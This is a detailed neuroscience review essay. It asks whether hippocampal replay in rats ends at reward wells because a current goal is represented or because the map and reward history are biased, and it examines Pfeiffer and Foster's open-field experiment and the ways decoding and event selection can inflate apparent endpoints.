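# Why hippocampal replay ends at reward sites: a represented goal or a biased map

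## Replay and the question its endpoints raise

In hippocampal replay, neurons in the hippocampus, a structure in the brain's temporal lobe, fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through a space the animal knows. Most of what neuroscientists know about replay comes from rats. A replay lasts a fraction of a second and happens while the animal sleeps or stands still. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, reported that when rats paused in an open arena, many of these paths ended at a well where the rats had learned to expect liquid chocolate.

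Replay could end at the well for two broad reasons. The brain may store the rat's current goal as a variable and generate a path to it. Or past experience may have shaped the rat's internal model of the arena so that paths drawn from it tend to end at the well, without any variable for the goal. Both explanations predict that paths will cluster at the well, so we cannot distinguish them from the clustering alone.

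### Place cells and the map

A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires when the animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. To find the field, experimenters implant fine electrodes, let a rat forage in a box, and mark on a plan of the box where the rat was each time the cell fired. In one example from *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018), firing peaks at 8.3 spikes a second inside the field. Other cells have fields elsewhere, and the fields of one or two hundred cells are enough to cover an arena.

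Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022) point out in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* that a place field is an average of a cell's firing over many visits, and that this firing can vary a good deal between visits. On a narrow track, many place cells fire mainly when the animal travels in one direction.

The hippocampal model of a space is called its map. Two features of the map matter for replay. One is which cells represent which places. The other is the strength of the links between places, meaning how readily activity passes from cells with fields in one place to cells with fields in the next.

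### Ripples, replay and theta sequences

When a rat stops to eat, groom or rest, or is in slow-wave sleep, electrodes in its hippocampus pick up sharp-wave ripples. These are bursts of fast oscillation, 140 to 250 cycles a second, that last 40 to 120 milliseconds and ride on a slower deflection of the electrical signal. Many place cells fire during a ripple. In replay, they fire in the order in which the animal would cross their fields along a path. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues put the typical duration of replay at 100 to 300 milliseconds and its speed at about 20 times that of the actual run.

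The length of a replayed path depends on the space and on which events the experimenters count. In a square arena two metres across, Pfeiffer and Foster found events that lasted 103.6 milliseconds on average and covered between 40 and 199 centimetres, after discarding sequences that were too short or too jumpy. In *Hippocampal Replay of Extended Experience*, Davidson, Kloosterman and Wilson (2009) found replays that crossed several metres of a 10.3-metre track at a median speed of about 8 metres a second. At that speed a six-metre path takes three quarters of a second, far longer than one ripple, and the long replays did span chains of several ripples.

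Replay is less closely tied to ripples than the usual definition suggests. In *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, Widloski and Foster (2025) searched for smoothly moving paths without requiring a ripple. About 20 per cent of the replays they found occurred with neither a ripple nor a burst of firing across the population. Most researchers look only within ripples or bursts, so they miss these events.

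Replay can run forwards or backwards. Suppose a rat runs along a track from left to right and cells A, B, C, D and E fire in that order. Forward replay repeats the order. Reverse replay runs from E to A, an order these cells never produce during running if they fire only on rightward runs. This preference for one direction lets experimenters tell the two apart. On the long track, Davidson and colleagues classed 40 per cent of replays as forward and 26 per cent as reverse, and could not assign the rest. A path that ends at a food well may therefore be a forward replay of a run to the well or a reverse replay of a run away from it.

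Replay can also follow paths the animal has never taken. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, describes rats on a two-choice maze that always ran from the central arm into the left or right arm, but whose replays sometimes went straight from the left arm to the right. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues cite replays through a stretch of track that the animals had seen but never entered. Since replay can join parts of a map in new ways, something other than where earlier runs ended must determine where a replayed path stops.

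Place cells also fire in rapid sequence while the animal moves. Movement is accompanied by theta, a rhythm of 6 to 12 cycles a second. Within each cycle, firing passes from cells with fields at or just behind the animal to cells with fields ahead of it. This is called a theta sequence, though Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) call it a "theta sweep" in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*. A cycle lasts roughly 80 to 170 milliseconds, which overlaps with the duration of a replay, but the sequence covers a shorter path. Theta sequences may help to make later replay possible, because cells with neighbouring fields fire close enough together in time to strengthen the connections between them. But theta sequences and replay are separate phenomena, so evidence that one points to a goal does not show whether the other does.

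### How experimenters read a path from spikes

Experimenters infer a replayed path by decoding. They use the place fields they measured while the animal moved to estimate which location a burst of spikes represents.

Researchers start with a table of how fast each cell fires at each location. They cut the replay into short slices, often of 10 or 20 milliseconds, and count each cell's spikes in each slice. For each location, they calculate how probable those counts would be if the animal were standing there. A location scores high if the cells that fired have fields there and the cells that stayed silent do not. They then scale the scores to add up to one, which gives a probability for each location. The common version of the method treats all locations as equally likely beforehand and each slice as independent of its neighbours. If the best estimates still form a smooth path, the smoothness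 therefore comes from the spikes rather than from an assumption in the method.

Some bursts will line up by chance. To guard against this, experimenters shuffle the data and decode it again a hundred times or more, with a new shuffle each time. They might, for instance, swap the place fields among the cells. They keep an event only if its path is better than nearly all of the shuffled ones. Davidson and colleagues applied three kinds of shuffle, and only 16 per cent of the candidate events they analysed passed all three.

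The endpoint of a replay is the last location decoded in an event kept after this processing. It is an estimate, and it depends on where the experimenters set the event's limits.

### The question in one expression

Where a replay ends depends partly on where it starts. Replays tend to start at the animal's current location, which is called initiation bias. On the 10.3-metre track, 40 per cent of replays began within 50 centimetres of the rat, compared with the 17 per cent expected if the rat's position made no difference. A rat that often pauses at a food well will therefore produce many replays that start there, but this does not explain why other replays end there.

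Termination bias means that more replays end at a location than a stated baseline predicts, so whether a location shows the bias can depend on which baseline is used. Pfeiffer and Foster's arena had 36 wells, so equal shares would give each well just under 3 per cent of the endpoints. A well with 10 per cent of the endpoints would have more than three times an equal share. But if the rat spent a fifth of the session at that well, and the baseline follows occupancy (the time an animal has spent at a location), 10 per cent would be only half of what the baseline predicts.

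One piece of notation keeps the possible influences apart. Write the chance that a replay ends at a given place as

P(e | s, M, H, G)

where the upright bar means "given", and

- e is the endpoint;
- s is the location where the replay starts;
- M is the map, including the strength of the links between places;
- H is the reward history, meaning how often and how recently each location has yielded reward, whether or not it is the goal now;
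- G is the current goal, the location that the animal must reach now to get reward.

Occupancy does not have its own letter because we assume that time spent at a place affects later replay by leaving a trace in the map.

Goal coding means that this probability changes with G when s, M and H are held fixed. The system then represents the current goal as a variable, and changing the goal is enough to move the endpoints. Biased sampling means that the probability does not change with G when s, M and H are held fixed, so P(e | s, M, H, G) equals P(e | s, M, H). Sequences drawn from the map still favour some places, perhaps heavily, but nothing in the process represents the current goal.

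In a hypothetical experiment, a rat has found food equally often and equally recently at two wells, A and B. It has also learned that a tone means food will be at A next and a buzzer means it will be at B. It hears each sound while waiting at the same spot. If 30 per cent of its replays end at A after the tone and 10 per cent after the buzzer, the goal has affected where replays end. If 20 per cent end at A after either sound, it has not, even if 20 per cent is many times what would be expected if endpoints were spread evenly over the floor.

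The tone also has a reward history, because reward has always followed it at A, and it may merely call up that memory. This would still be goal coding under the definition, which requires only some state of the system that differs with the present target. That state could be a plan, a retrieved memory or a signal from another part of the brain.

Much of the literature debates what replay is for. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) set out the two leading views of replay in waking animals. One is that it retrieves possible future experiences to inform the next choice, and the other is that it maintains memories for later use. Comrie and colleagues doubt that replay must refer to the past or the future. Why a replay ends where it does is a narrower question, and answering one question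 does not answer the other. Replays could follow the current goal without affecting what the rat does next, and a biased sample with no goal in it could still guide the rat to food if the places it favours are good places to go.

### Possible causes of an endpoint at reward

At least five things could put endpoints at a reward site:

- Measurement. The decoding, or the rules for choosing events, may place the end of a path at the site when the spikes do not justify it. The fault then lies in the estimate of e.
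- Crowding of place fields. If there are more fields per unit of area near reward than elsewhere, which is one form of over-representation, activity that spreads through the map may settle there more often. This works through M.
- Well-worn paths. Rats run to food again and again, and the repetition may strengthen the links along those routes, so that a replay which sets off along one tends to follow it to its usual end. This also works through M.
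- Selection by past reward. Some rule may favour places that have paid off before, whether or not they will pay now. This works through H.
- A goal signal. An input that stands for the present target may steer the sequence towards it. Only this cause needs G.

The causes can be hard to tell apart even in theory. Pfeiffer sketches two mechanisms that would each carry a replay across an open floor to a reward. In one, the ordinary map is joined by a second map that gives the distance and direction from any location to an important place. In the other, connections between cells grow stronger near the reward, and the resulting slope in connection strength pulls the activity towards it. If the reward moved, the slope would keep pulling replays to the old site until the connections changed, whereas a map of distance and direction could in principle switch to the new site as soon as the rat knew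 of it.

Several causes may also be at work in the same animal. A goal signal could set the general direction while strong links determine the route, and a cluster of place fields around the well could make the last few decoded positions look more certain than the rest. The causes may reinforce one another, since reward brings more visits, which increase occupancy and perhaps strengthen links. Pfeiffer and Foster even raise the possibility that replays shape where place cells fire, rather than the reverse. So evidence for one cause is rarely evidence against another, and the goal's share can be seen only when the goal changes and the other causes stay the same.

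### Why the current goal and reward history are easy to confuse

That condition is hard to meet, because in most tasks the goal is also the most rewarded place. For example, when a rat shuttles between food at both ends of a track and pauses at the left end, its current goal is the right end. The right end is also where it has been fed dozens of times, where it has spent much of the session, and where the only available path finishes. A replay that runs to the right end therefore fits every explanation on the list. Gillespie and colleagues point out that nearly all earlier tasks had rats run repeatedly to a few fixed reward sites, which makes it difficult to separate replay of past rewarded experience from replay of a possible future.

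If nothing signals that the reward has moved, an experimenter cannot change the goal (G) while holding the reward history (H) fixed. The rat can learn of the new goal only by finding food there, which also changes its reward history. After a few more visits, the new site is the most recently rewarded place in the room, and the links leading to it may have strengthened. An experimenter can separate G from H only under special conditions, such as when a cue or rule picks out one of several equally rewarded sites, or when a site with a long record of reward no longer provides food and the rat has learned this.

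Studies of theta sequences face a similar problem with direction. Yu and colleagues note that animals tend to turn towards places of interest and move straight to them, so goal direction, movement direction and head direction usually coincide.

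## The open-field experiment in which replay ran to a remembered well

Pfeiffer and Foster designed a task in which some of these coincidences no longer hold. In the 2018 review, Pfeiffer credits Singer and colleagues with the first clear evidence that replay can match an upcoming choice, but their maze had only two options. Pfeiffer and Foster used an open floor with 36 possible food locations and changed the most important one every day.

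### The task and the recordings

The two-metre arena had a six-by-six grid of wells set level with the floor, and the experimenters could silently fill or empty any well through tubes underneath. Each day one well served as HOME, and at the start of the session only HOME held chocolate milk. Once the rat had found and drunk it, the experimenters filled one of the other 35 wells, chosen at random (the RANDOM well). They refilled HOME only after the rat had found and drunk the milk in the RANDOM well. The session continued to alternate between a search for a RANDOM well and a return to HOME, with no cue to signal the change. The rats had learned this alternation during weeks of training.

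Each day's HOME was a well that had never been HOME before, although the rats had sometimes found milk there when it was a RANDOM well. The rats evidently remembered where HOME was, because they reached it faster and by shorter paths than they reached RANDOM wells, even though the shortest possible routes were matched. If they had been able to smell or see which well was full, they would have gone straight to the RANDOM wells too.

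Pfeiffer and Foster recorded four rats on two consecutive days each, with 40 tetrodes (bundles of four fine wires) in each rat's hippocampus. Between 103 and 250 cells were active in a session. They looked for bursts of firing while the rat stood still, decoded each burst in 20-millisecond windows, and found the longest stretch in which the decoded location moved less than 20 centimetres from one step to the next. If that stretch had at least ten steps and its two ends were at least 40 centimetres apart, they classed it as a "trajectory event". Between a quarter and 44 per cent of the bursts in each session met these criteria, giving 2,028 events in total. Every event scored higher than at least 98 per cent of its shuffled versions, and the vast majority coincided with ripples, so they count as replays in the ordinary sense.

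### More replays ended at HOME than at any other well

To account for initiation bias, Pfeiffer and Foster separated replays that occurred while the rat was at HOME (home-events) from those that occurred while it was elsewhere (away-events). Initiation bias cannot explain why an away-event would end at HOME. They also excluded the area within 15 centimetres of the rat from the counts for each well.

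They then divided the floor into 36 equal regions, one around each well, and counted the away-events whose last decoded location fell in each. HOME's region had the most. It was an outlier on both days (p = 0.0007 and p = 0.0006) by Grubbs' test, which checks whether the most extreme value in a set lies too far from the others to belong with them. HOME was also an outlier when they summed the decoded probability over the whole of every away-event, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.023 and p = 0.011).

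The endpoint count matters more here than summed probability, which would also rise if replays passed over HOME on their way somewhere else, or started at HOME and ran back to the rat. The test pools events from all four rats, so it shows that HOME stood out in the combined data but not how evenly the four animals contributed.

When HOME moved on the second day, the excess of replays moved with it. The excess would have stayed in the same place if a permanent feature of the room, such as a favourite corner or a landmark on the wall, had caused it.

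### What each control rules out

Time spent at a well had no visible effect on replay in this task, so it probably doesn't explain why replays ended at HOME. The rats spent more time at some other wells than at HOME, but these wells received less of the decoded probability than HOME did. They received no more than wells where the rats had spent little time (p = 0.91 and p = 0.82 on the two days). However, if replay follows the paths a rat runs most often, the number of runs to a well should matter more than the time spent there, and every return trip in the session ended at HOME.

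Pfeiffer and Foster also found that the spatial distribution of place fields could not account for the excess. Pfeiffer revisited this question in 2022 with more detailed measurements.

Recent reward alone does not seem to explain why replay favoured HOME. The last other well to provide milk is HOME for a rat that has just drunk at a RANDOM well, and the previous RANDOM well for a rat that has just drunk at HOME. If replay simply ran to that well, home-events should favour the previous RANDOM well as strongly as away-events favour HOME. To compare the two, Pfeiffer and Foster rotated and stretched the decoded map of each replay so that the rat's position always fell on one fixed point and the well of interest on another. Away-events represented HOME strongly, but home-events represented the previous RANDOM well only weakly. Home-events also weakly represented the next RANDOM well, which served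 as a baseline because the rat could not know where it would be.

This is good evidence against a rule based only on the latest reward, but weaker evidence for Pfeiffer and Foster's interpretation that the rats' replays left out the previous RANDOM well because it was irrelevant. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, reported that after a rat stops moving, its replays avoid the path it has just taken. A rat usually reaches HOME from the previous RANDOM well by a fairly direct route, but it reaches a RANDOM well from HOME after a long, wandering search. Avoiding the path just taken would suppress replays to the previous RANDOM well more than replays to HOME, regardless of where the rat wanted to go next.

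Pfeiffer and Foster could also test whether the replays were copies of earlier runs. No RANDOM well came up twice in the first 19 trials of a session, so each return to HOME started from a well the rat had not yet run home from in the task. The excess at HOME was present in these trials too, so it cannot have come from replays copying a complete earlier run from that well to HOME. The replays could still have copied pieces of earlier runs. Neighbouring wells were only about 33 centimetres apart, and after ten trials a rat had approached HOME from many sides, so a new starting point often lay close to a route it had already used. A replay that joined such a route and followed it to HOME would look like a newly composed path.

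### Replay before trips to HOME and before trips elsewhere

Pfeiffer and Foster also compared the replayed path with the path the rat took next. They drew rings around the rat's position, starting at a radius of 15 centimetres, with the radius increasing by two centimetres each time. On each ring they marked where the replayed path first crossed and where the rat crossed as it left, and measured the angle between the two points. For away-events, these angles clustered around zero, while the angles between the replayed path and the path by which the rat had arrived were much more widely scattered.

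Avoiding the path just taken would widen the gap between these two results. It would not by itself make replays closely match the future path, because on an open floor most directions lead neither back nor onward along the rat's route. The rats also weren't just replaying whatever lay in front of them. While standing still, they showed no tendency to face HOME or the path they were about to take, and the replays matched the future path better than they matched head direction. According to *Awake replay* (2025), a review of the rodent work, there is only marginal evidence that rats use such replays to choose a route.

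The most informative comparison for the endpoint question is between away-events before trips to HOME and those before trips elsewhere. Both kinds matched the path the rat was about to take, but HOME was less strongly represented before trips elsewhere (p = 0.0096). Neither the map nor the number of times HOME had yielded milk changes much from one pause to the next. If replays were drawn only from the map and the reward history, and started from the same places, HOME should have been equally prominent before both kinds of trip.

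That last condition may not hold, because the experimenters sorted the pauses by where the rat went next and did not control where it went. A rat that pauses near HOME is more likely to go there or cross it next, and a replay that starts near HOME has a shorter distance to cover to end there. The starting location, s in the notation above, may therefore have differed between the two groups along with the goal. Goal coding predicts the result, and a fixed preference for HOME alone does not easily explain it, but a comparison matched for starting location would be considerably stronger evidence.

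### The reservations in the 2013 paper

Pfeiffer and Foster were more careful about mechanism than their title might suggest. They write that "low-level mechanisms might have contributed", such as the spatial distribution of place cells' firing rates, but add that this distribution did not account for how precisely the replays depicted HOME. They also think it equally possible that replays shape the firing rates. If so, extra firing at a goal would not show that the firing came first and caused the replays to go there.

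They make a similar concession about learned routes. They think simple models in which the hippocampus stores routes as the animal runs them do not easily explain the switch between trips to HOME and trips elsewhere, or the new combinations of start and finish. But they allow that such a model might explain some of this if the stored routes also carried a context that differed with the goal. That model would still encode the goal, so the concession weakens the goal account less than it may seem to. It would, however, make the goal a label on remembered routes instead of the starting point of a calculation.

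### The same recordings nine years later

The 2013 results were averages over whole sessions. In *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples*, Pfeiffer (2022) reanalyzed the same eight recordings trial by trial.

The rats' paths to HOME grew shorter and quicker over the first six trials and then stopped improving, while their searches for RANDOM wells did not improve. Pfeiffer took trials 1 to 4 as the learning phase and trials 8 to 11 as the retrieval phase. The rats also learned the alternation between HOME and RANDOM wells. Even late in learning, when they ran straight to HOME in the other half of the trial, they crossed HOME's region no more often than any other while searching for a RANDOM well. If they had learned only that HOME was often rewarded, they would have kept going back to check it.

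Pfeiffer then looked for signs that the map had changed in favour of HOME, and found none. Of 1,188 excitatory cells, 1,172 had place fields both when the rat was searching and when it was returning, and the fields were very similar in the two conditions. While the rat moved, the recorded cells together fired 196.1 spikes a second at HOME and 185.4 at the other wells, a difference well within chance (p > 0.7). Cells that fired most near HOME did not have larger or smaller fields than other cells, and their spikes carried no more information about location. Firing inside place fields increased as the rats learned, but across the whole arena.

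If the same cells have the same fields in both halves of the task, the arrangement of fields cannot explain why the strength of HOME in replay differs between trips to HOME and trips elsewhere. It could still contribute to the overall excess, and the firing rates are weaker evidence against this than the p-value suggests. Pfeiffer gives an uncertainty of 36.9 spikes a second for the firing rate at HOME. If this is a standard error, which is how the paper expresses the uncertainty of its other means, the plausible range is roughly 122 to 270 spikes a second, or from a third below the other wells to almost half above them. With only eight sessions, and so eight values for HOME, the test could easily have missed a moderate surplus of firing.

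### Did place fields crowd around HOME?

The published cell counts allow a more direct check, which is not in Pfeiffer's paper. Pfeiffer sorted the 1,188 cells by where they fired most, and 44 of them had their peak nearer to HOME than to any other well. The regions around the 36 wells are equal in size, so if the peaks were spread evenly, each region would have 1,188 / 36 = 33. HOME had 11 more than that, or a third more.

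If each cell's peak fell in a region at random, the count for one region would have a standard deviation of √(1,188 × 1/36 × 35/36), or about 5.7. The surplus at HOME is a little under two standard deviations, which is suggestive but short of the usual threshold for a two-sided test. The data are compatible with anything from no crowding at HOME to about three quarters more cells than an even share.

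By contrast, Pfeiffer counted 235 cells with peaks nearest one of the eight wells around HOME, where an even spread would give 264. HOME and its neighbours together had 279 cells, compared with an expected 297, so fields did not gather in the general area of the goal. Either a few fields shifted from the neighbouring wells to HOME itself, or the excess at HOME and the shortfall around it are both noise.

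The calculation is rough, and most of its faults make the surplus less certain. Place fields are unevenly spread even on a floor with no goal, so counts will vary more between regions than the formula allows. Some cells may have been recorded on both days and counted twice. A cell with several fields is counted only once, at its highest peak. If HOME was ever at the edge of the grid, it had fewer than eight neighbours and the expected figure of 264 is too high. A better baseline would be the number of peaks at the same well on a day when it was not HOME.

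Pfeiffer's conclusion that fields did not accumulate at the goal is therefore reasonable if it refers to large effects. The recordings do not show a concentration of cells around HOME heavy enough to clearly draw replays there. They cannot exclude a surplus of a third, so crowding may have contributed to the endpoints. Pfeiffer argues that crowding should be small here because HOME changed daily and the rats came to it from many directions, so they did not repeat any single route often enough to alter the map much.

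### When HOME first appeared in replay

The most surprising result of the reanalysis is about timing. For each replay, Pfeiffer excluded the region the rat was in and measured how strongly the rest of the event represented HOME, the previous RANDOM well and the remaining wells. Each trial had few ripples, so the measurements are running averages over four trials.

During the learning phase, replays that traced a smooth path hardly represented HOME at all. HOME appeared in them quite suddenly, around trials 7 and 8, and stayed for the remainder of the session. By that time the rats had already reached their best performance. Whatever these replays contribute, then, they are unlikely to be how the rat first learned where HOME was. (The theta sequences in these recordings favoured the direction of movement over that of HOME in Pfeiffer's analysis, although Yu and colleagues later found a bias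 towards HOME in them.)

Many ripples fail the test for a continuous path because the decoded location jumps about. These ripples represented HOME earlier than smooth replays did, with the representation rising during the first few trials and later declining. Their activity reached HOME without passing through the places in between. In the learning phase, rats also returned to HOME sooner after a ripple that represented it than after one that did not. That comparison includes only 10 ripples with HOME and 27 without, and it combines smooth replays with the others.

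If a replay needed only a goal signal to run to HOME, smooth replays should have reached it as soon as the rats knew where it was, which they evidently did by trial 6 at the latest. The delay suggests that something else had to develop first. Pfeiffer proposes that connections within the hippocampus must change before activity can travel to the goal along a continuous path, even in an arena the rat knows well. On that view, the early jumps show that the hippocampus already distinguished HOME from other places, and the later replays show that the connections leading to it had grown strong enough to carry a sequence there. But an account with no goal signal fits the delay just as well, because repeated runs and rewards would also take several trials to bias the map. In any case, the gap between trial 6 and trial 7 or 8 is too narrow to support a strong conclusion from data averaged over four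 trials.

The timing changes how to read the control with new starting points. Pfeiffer and Foster found the excess at HOME by pooling the first 19 trials. Since smooth replays hardly represented HOME in the earliest of these, the result must come mainly from about trial 7 onwards. By then the rat had drunk at HOME about seven times and had run to it from about six different wells, so HOME was a well-practised destination even though the pairing of start and finish was still new.

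### The current goal was also the most rewarded well

Here again, the current goal is hard to separate from reward history. In a session of 30 trials, a rat received milk at HOME about 30 times. No RANDOM well came up twice in the first 19 trials, or more than once in any 15 consecutive trials, so no other well can have given milk more than twice. When a rat paused at a RANDOM well after finishing its milk, HOME was both the place it had to reach next and by far the most often rewarded place that day. Replays that ended there could have depended on either G or H.

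Comparing HOME with the previous RANDOM well does not separate the effect of being the goal from the effect of past reward, because the wells differed in both respects. HOME was sometimes the goal and had been rewarded many times, while the previous RANDOM well was no longer the goal and had usually been rewarded once. Moving HOME overnight helps a little, because replays favoured the new HOME even though the old one had been rewarded just as heavily the day before. A preference based on past reward would therefore have to give yesterday's rewards less weight than today's, which is ordinary for memory. Replays may still have run to HOME because it had been rewarded so often, and not because the rat was about to go there, a possibility that other researchers later took up.

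## How decoding can create or exaggerate an endpoint at reward

Whether the goal or past reward draws replays to a well matters only if the extra endpoints are real. Experimenters infer endpoints in several steps, and most of those steps work better at locations where more of the recorded cells have fields. If many of the recorded cells have fields near reward, the analysis may find extra endpoints there even when replays end at every well equally often.

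van der Meer, Kemere and Diba, in *Progress and issues in second-order analysis of hippocampal replay* (2020), separate two kinds of question. A first-order question is whether the activity in a ripple differs from chance, for example whether the cells fire in the order of a path. A second-order question compares the content of replay between places or times, such as the left and right arms of a maze. Whether more replays end at reward than elsewhere is a second-order question, and a method that reliably detects sequences can still get the answer wrong.

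### Which bursts count as events

The first step is to pick out bursts of firing. Pfeiffer and Foster counted the spikes from all their cells in each millisecond while the rat was moving slower than 5 centimetres a second, smoothed the counts, and looked for peaks more than three standard deviations above the mean. Each event lasted from when the smoothed count rose above the mean until it fell back. They discarded events in which fewer than 10 per cent of the cells fired. Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, instead set a fixed minimum of five active place cells, as does *Hippocampal Place Cell Sequences Are Impaired in a Rat Model* (2025).

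A minimum number of cells can favour one place strongly. Suppose that 30 recorded cells have fields at the goal and 15 have fields at another well, and that each cell fires with probability 0.2 when a replay reaches its field. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that each replay involves only the cells at one of the two wells. On average six cells will fire at the goal and three at the other well, so a minimum of five falls between the two averages. The chance that at least five of N cells fire is

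1 − Σ C(N, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(N − k), summed over k = 0 to 4,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cells from N. This gives 74 per cent for the goal and 16 per cent for the other well. If the brain produces 100 replays of each, the experimenters will find about 74 and 16, and equal rates will look like a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on the minimum:

| Cells that must fire | Detected at the goal (30 cells) | Detected elsewhere (15 cells) | Apparent ratio |
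|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 5 | 74% | 16% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 7 | 39% | 2% | 22 to 1 |

Real replays cross many place fields on the way to their endpoint, which dilutes the effect of extra fields there. Suppose an experimenter records 200 cells, 100 of which have fields along a path, and requires at least 20 cells to fire. With the same firing probability, the experimenter will detect 54 per cent of replays of that path. If a similar path ends at a well with ten extra cells, the figure rises to 72 per cent, but with one or two extra cells it rises only to 56 or 58 per cent. The open-field recordings are closer to this last case, because HOME's surplus of 11 cells was spread over eight sessions. A minimum cell count therefore probably contributed little to the excess of endpoints at HOME, though it could matter a great deal in a task where many fields cluster around reward.

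Widloski and Foster found that bursts depend on which places a replay crosses. They had three rats search for chocolate among nine wells in a small arena with movable barriers, and measured how strongly the whole population fired as replays passed through each part of the floor. In all 37 sessions, firing was stronger where more place fields overlapped. Ripple power increased with the density of fields in 20 sessions, but with closeness to reward in only five. Experimenters who select only replays with a burst or a ripple will therefore tend to pick those that cross densely covered places, whether or not those places are rewarded.

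Their own detector, which requires neither a burst nor a ripple, avoids this filter by decoding the whole of each pause. Replays with neither a ripple nor a burst were more common at a Random well, just before the rat set off for the Home well, than at the Home well. Requiring a burst therefore misses more replays in the pauses that matter most for the goal account. But the detector still needs enough spikes to recover a smooth path, so it is more likely to miss replays of sparsely covered places.

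### From spikes to a location

As a formula, the decoding step that turns the spikes in one short slice into a probability for each location is

P(x | n) ∝ P(x) ∏ f_i(x)^(n_i) exp(−τ Σ f_i(x))

Here

- x is a location, and P(x | n) is its probability given the spikes in the slice;
- n is the list of spike counts, and n_i is the number of spikes from cell i;
- f_i(x) is the average firing rate of cell i at x while the animal was moving, which is the cell's place field;
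- τ is the length of the slice, often 0.02 seconds;
- P(x) is the prior, meaning the probability of x before the spikes are taken into account;
- ∏ and Σ mean that the terms for all the cells are multiplied together or added up;
- exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to one across all locations.

The formula follows from assuming that each cell spikes randomly and independently, with an average of τ f_i(x) spikes per slice at location x. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts, the probability that cell i fires n_i spikes is (τ f_i(x))^(n_i) exp(−τ f_i(x)) / n_i!. Multiplying these probabilities across cells and dropping the factors that don't depend on location gives every term in the formula except the prior.

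The prior can create a termination bias by itself. Suppose an experimenter sets the prior equal to occupancy, and the rat spent 20 per cent of the session at the goal and 2 per cent at another well. The prior odds are then ten to one for the goal over the other well. Even if the spikes in a slice are four times as likely at the other well, the decoder will still place the slice at the goal, by 2.5 to one. Pfeiffer and Foster avoided this by giving every location the same prior. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) uses a decoding formula with no prior term, which has the same effect.

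The decoder multiplies the evidence from each cell, so its estimates are more certain where there are more cells. If a cell fires ten times as fast at well A as at well B, one spike from it multiplies the odds of A over B by about 10. One spike from each of two such cells multiplies the odds by about 100, and one from each of four by about 10,000. As van der Meer and colleagues point out, a small difference in the number of recorded cells can therefore lead to a large difference in decoded output. This affects any measure that sums probabilities or requires a minimum probability. It matters less when endpoints are counted using only the most probable location.

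The exponential term has the opposite effect, lowering the probability of places where many cells should have fired but did not. Suppose the recorded cells together fire 200 spikes a second at the goal and 100 at another well. If a slice of 0.02 seconds contains no spikes, the other well is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as the goal.

This corrects properly for uneven coverage only if cells fire as fast in replay as in running. Van der Meer and colleagues note that studies using this decoder generally assume this, although firing rates in ripples can differ from those during behaviour. If every cell fires g times as fast in replay, the last term should be exp(−gτ Σ f_i(x)). Leaving out g multiplies the weight of each location by exp((g − 1)τ Σ f_i(x)). When g is above 1, this factor is largest where the summed rate is highest. If firing doubles, the goal in this example gets 7.4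 times too much weight relative to the other well. If firing is slower than in running, the error favours the other well.

In the open-field recordings, the summed rate at HOME was about 11 spikes a second higher than at the other wells, so a doubling of firing would give HOME an advantage of only about 1.24 to one in each slice. That could change the decoded location when a slice's spikes barely distinguish HOME from another place, but not when they clearly favor the other place.

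The place fields used for decoding are estimates. If a rat runs through one part of a maze more often than another, experimenters measure the fields there more precisely, and replays of that part match them better. Fields can also drift, so fields measured at one time fit later replays less well. Rats run to a reward site repeatedly, which gives the site an advantage in decoding even if the brain represents all places equally well.

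### Where the path is cut off

Rules about smoothness and length then determine which slice is last. Pfeiffer and Foster started a new 20-millisecond slice every 5 milliseconds, so neighbouring slices shared three quarters of their recording time. The overlap makes a decoded path look smoother than separate slices would. They trimmed both ends of each event until the first and last slices each held at least two spikes, then applied their 20-centimetre limit on jumps.

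These rules can make a replay appear to end at a place it only passed through. A replay might run through the goal and into a part of the floor where few recorded cells have fields. Total firing may drop below the mean as the replay leaves the goal, which ends the event there. If it does not, the later slices may be trimmed for having too few spikes. With the summed rates in the example above, a slice at the goal holds four spikes on average and has a 91 per cent chance of containing at least two, while a slice beyond it holds two on average and has a 59 per cent chance. Even slices with enough spikes may decode so poorly that the location jumps by more than 20 centimetres, and the truncation rule then removes the rest of the path.

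Laboratories select and trim replay events differently. In 2026, Yu and colleagues kept the 20-centimetre rule and excluded events in which the rat was within 50 centimetres of the goal. *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* (2025) describes a method that uses 40-millisecond windows on a track and removes end windows only if they held no spikes or lay more than half the track from their neighbours. Takigawa and colleagues tested each half of a burst as well as the whole, to avoid losing replays whose start or end decoded badly. If only the first half passes, the endpoint falls in the middle of the burst.

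The same burst could therefore have several endpoints. At 8 metres a second, the median speed that Davidson and colleagues measured on their long track, moving the cut by 20 milliseconds shifts the endpoint by 16 centimetres, half the distance between neighbouring wells in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena. A real excess at reward should remain after reasonable changes to the cutting rules and after any one cell is left out. *Constructing future behavior* describes a way to test for dependence on single cells, by decoding each replay repeatedly and leaving out a different active neuron each time.

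### What shuffle tests leave out

Shuffle tests guard against chance sequences, but they do not correct these biases. Experimenters either swap the place fields among the cells or shift each field by a random distance. Both methods break the match between the order of firing and the order of places, so the comparison tests only whether that match could have arisen by chance.

Pfeiffer and Foster shuffled each event 5,000 times by each of these two methods. They calculated p as (m + 1) / 5,001, where m is the number of shuffled versions that also qualified as trajectory events. A small p is good evidence that a particular burst traces a path, but it does not measure how many replays to other wells the experimenters missed.

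In the worked example, all 90 detected events could be genuine and easily pass both shuffles, but the goal's share of them would still be 82 per cent, when its true share is half. Adding more shuffles or requiring a smaller p would not recover the 84 missing events at the other well.

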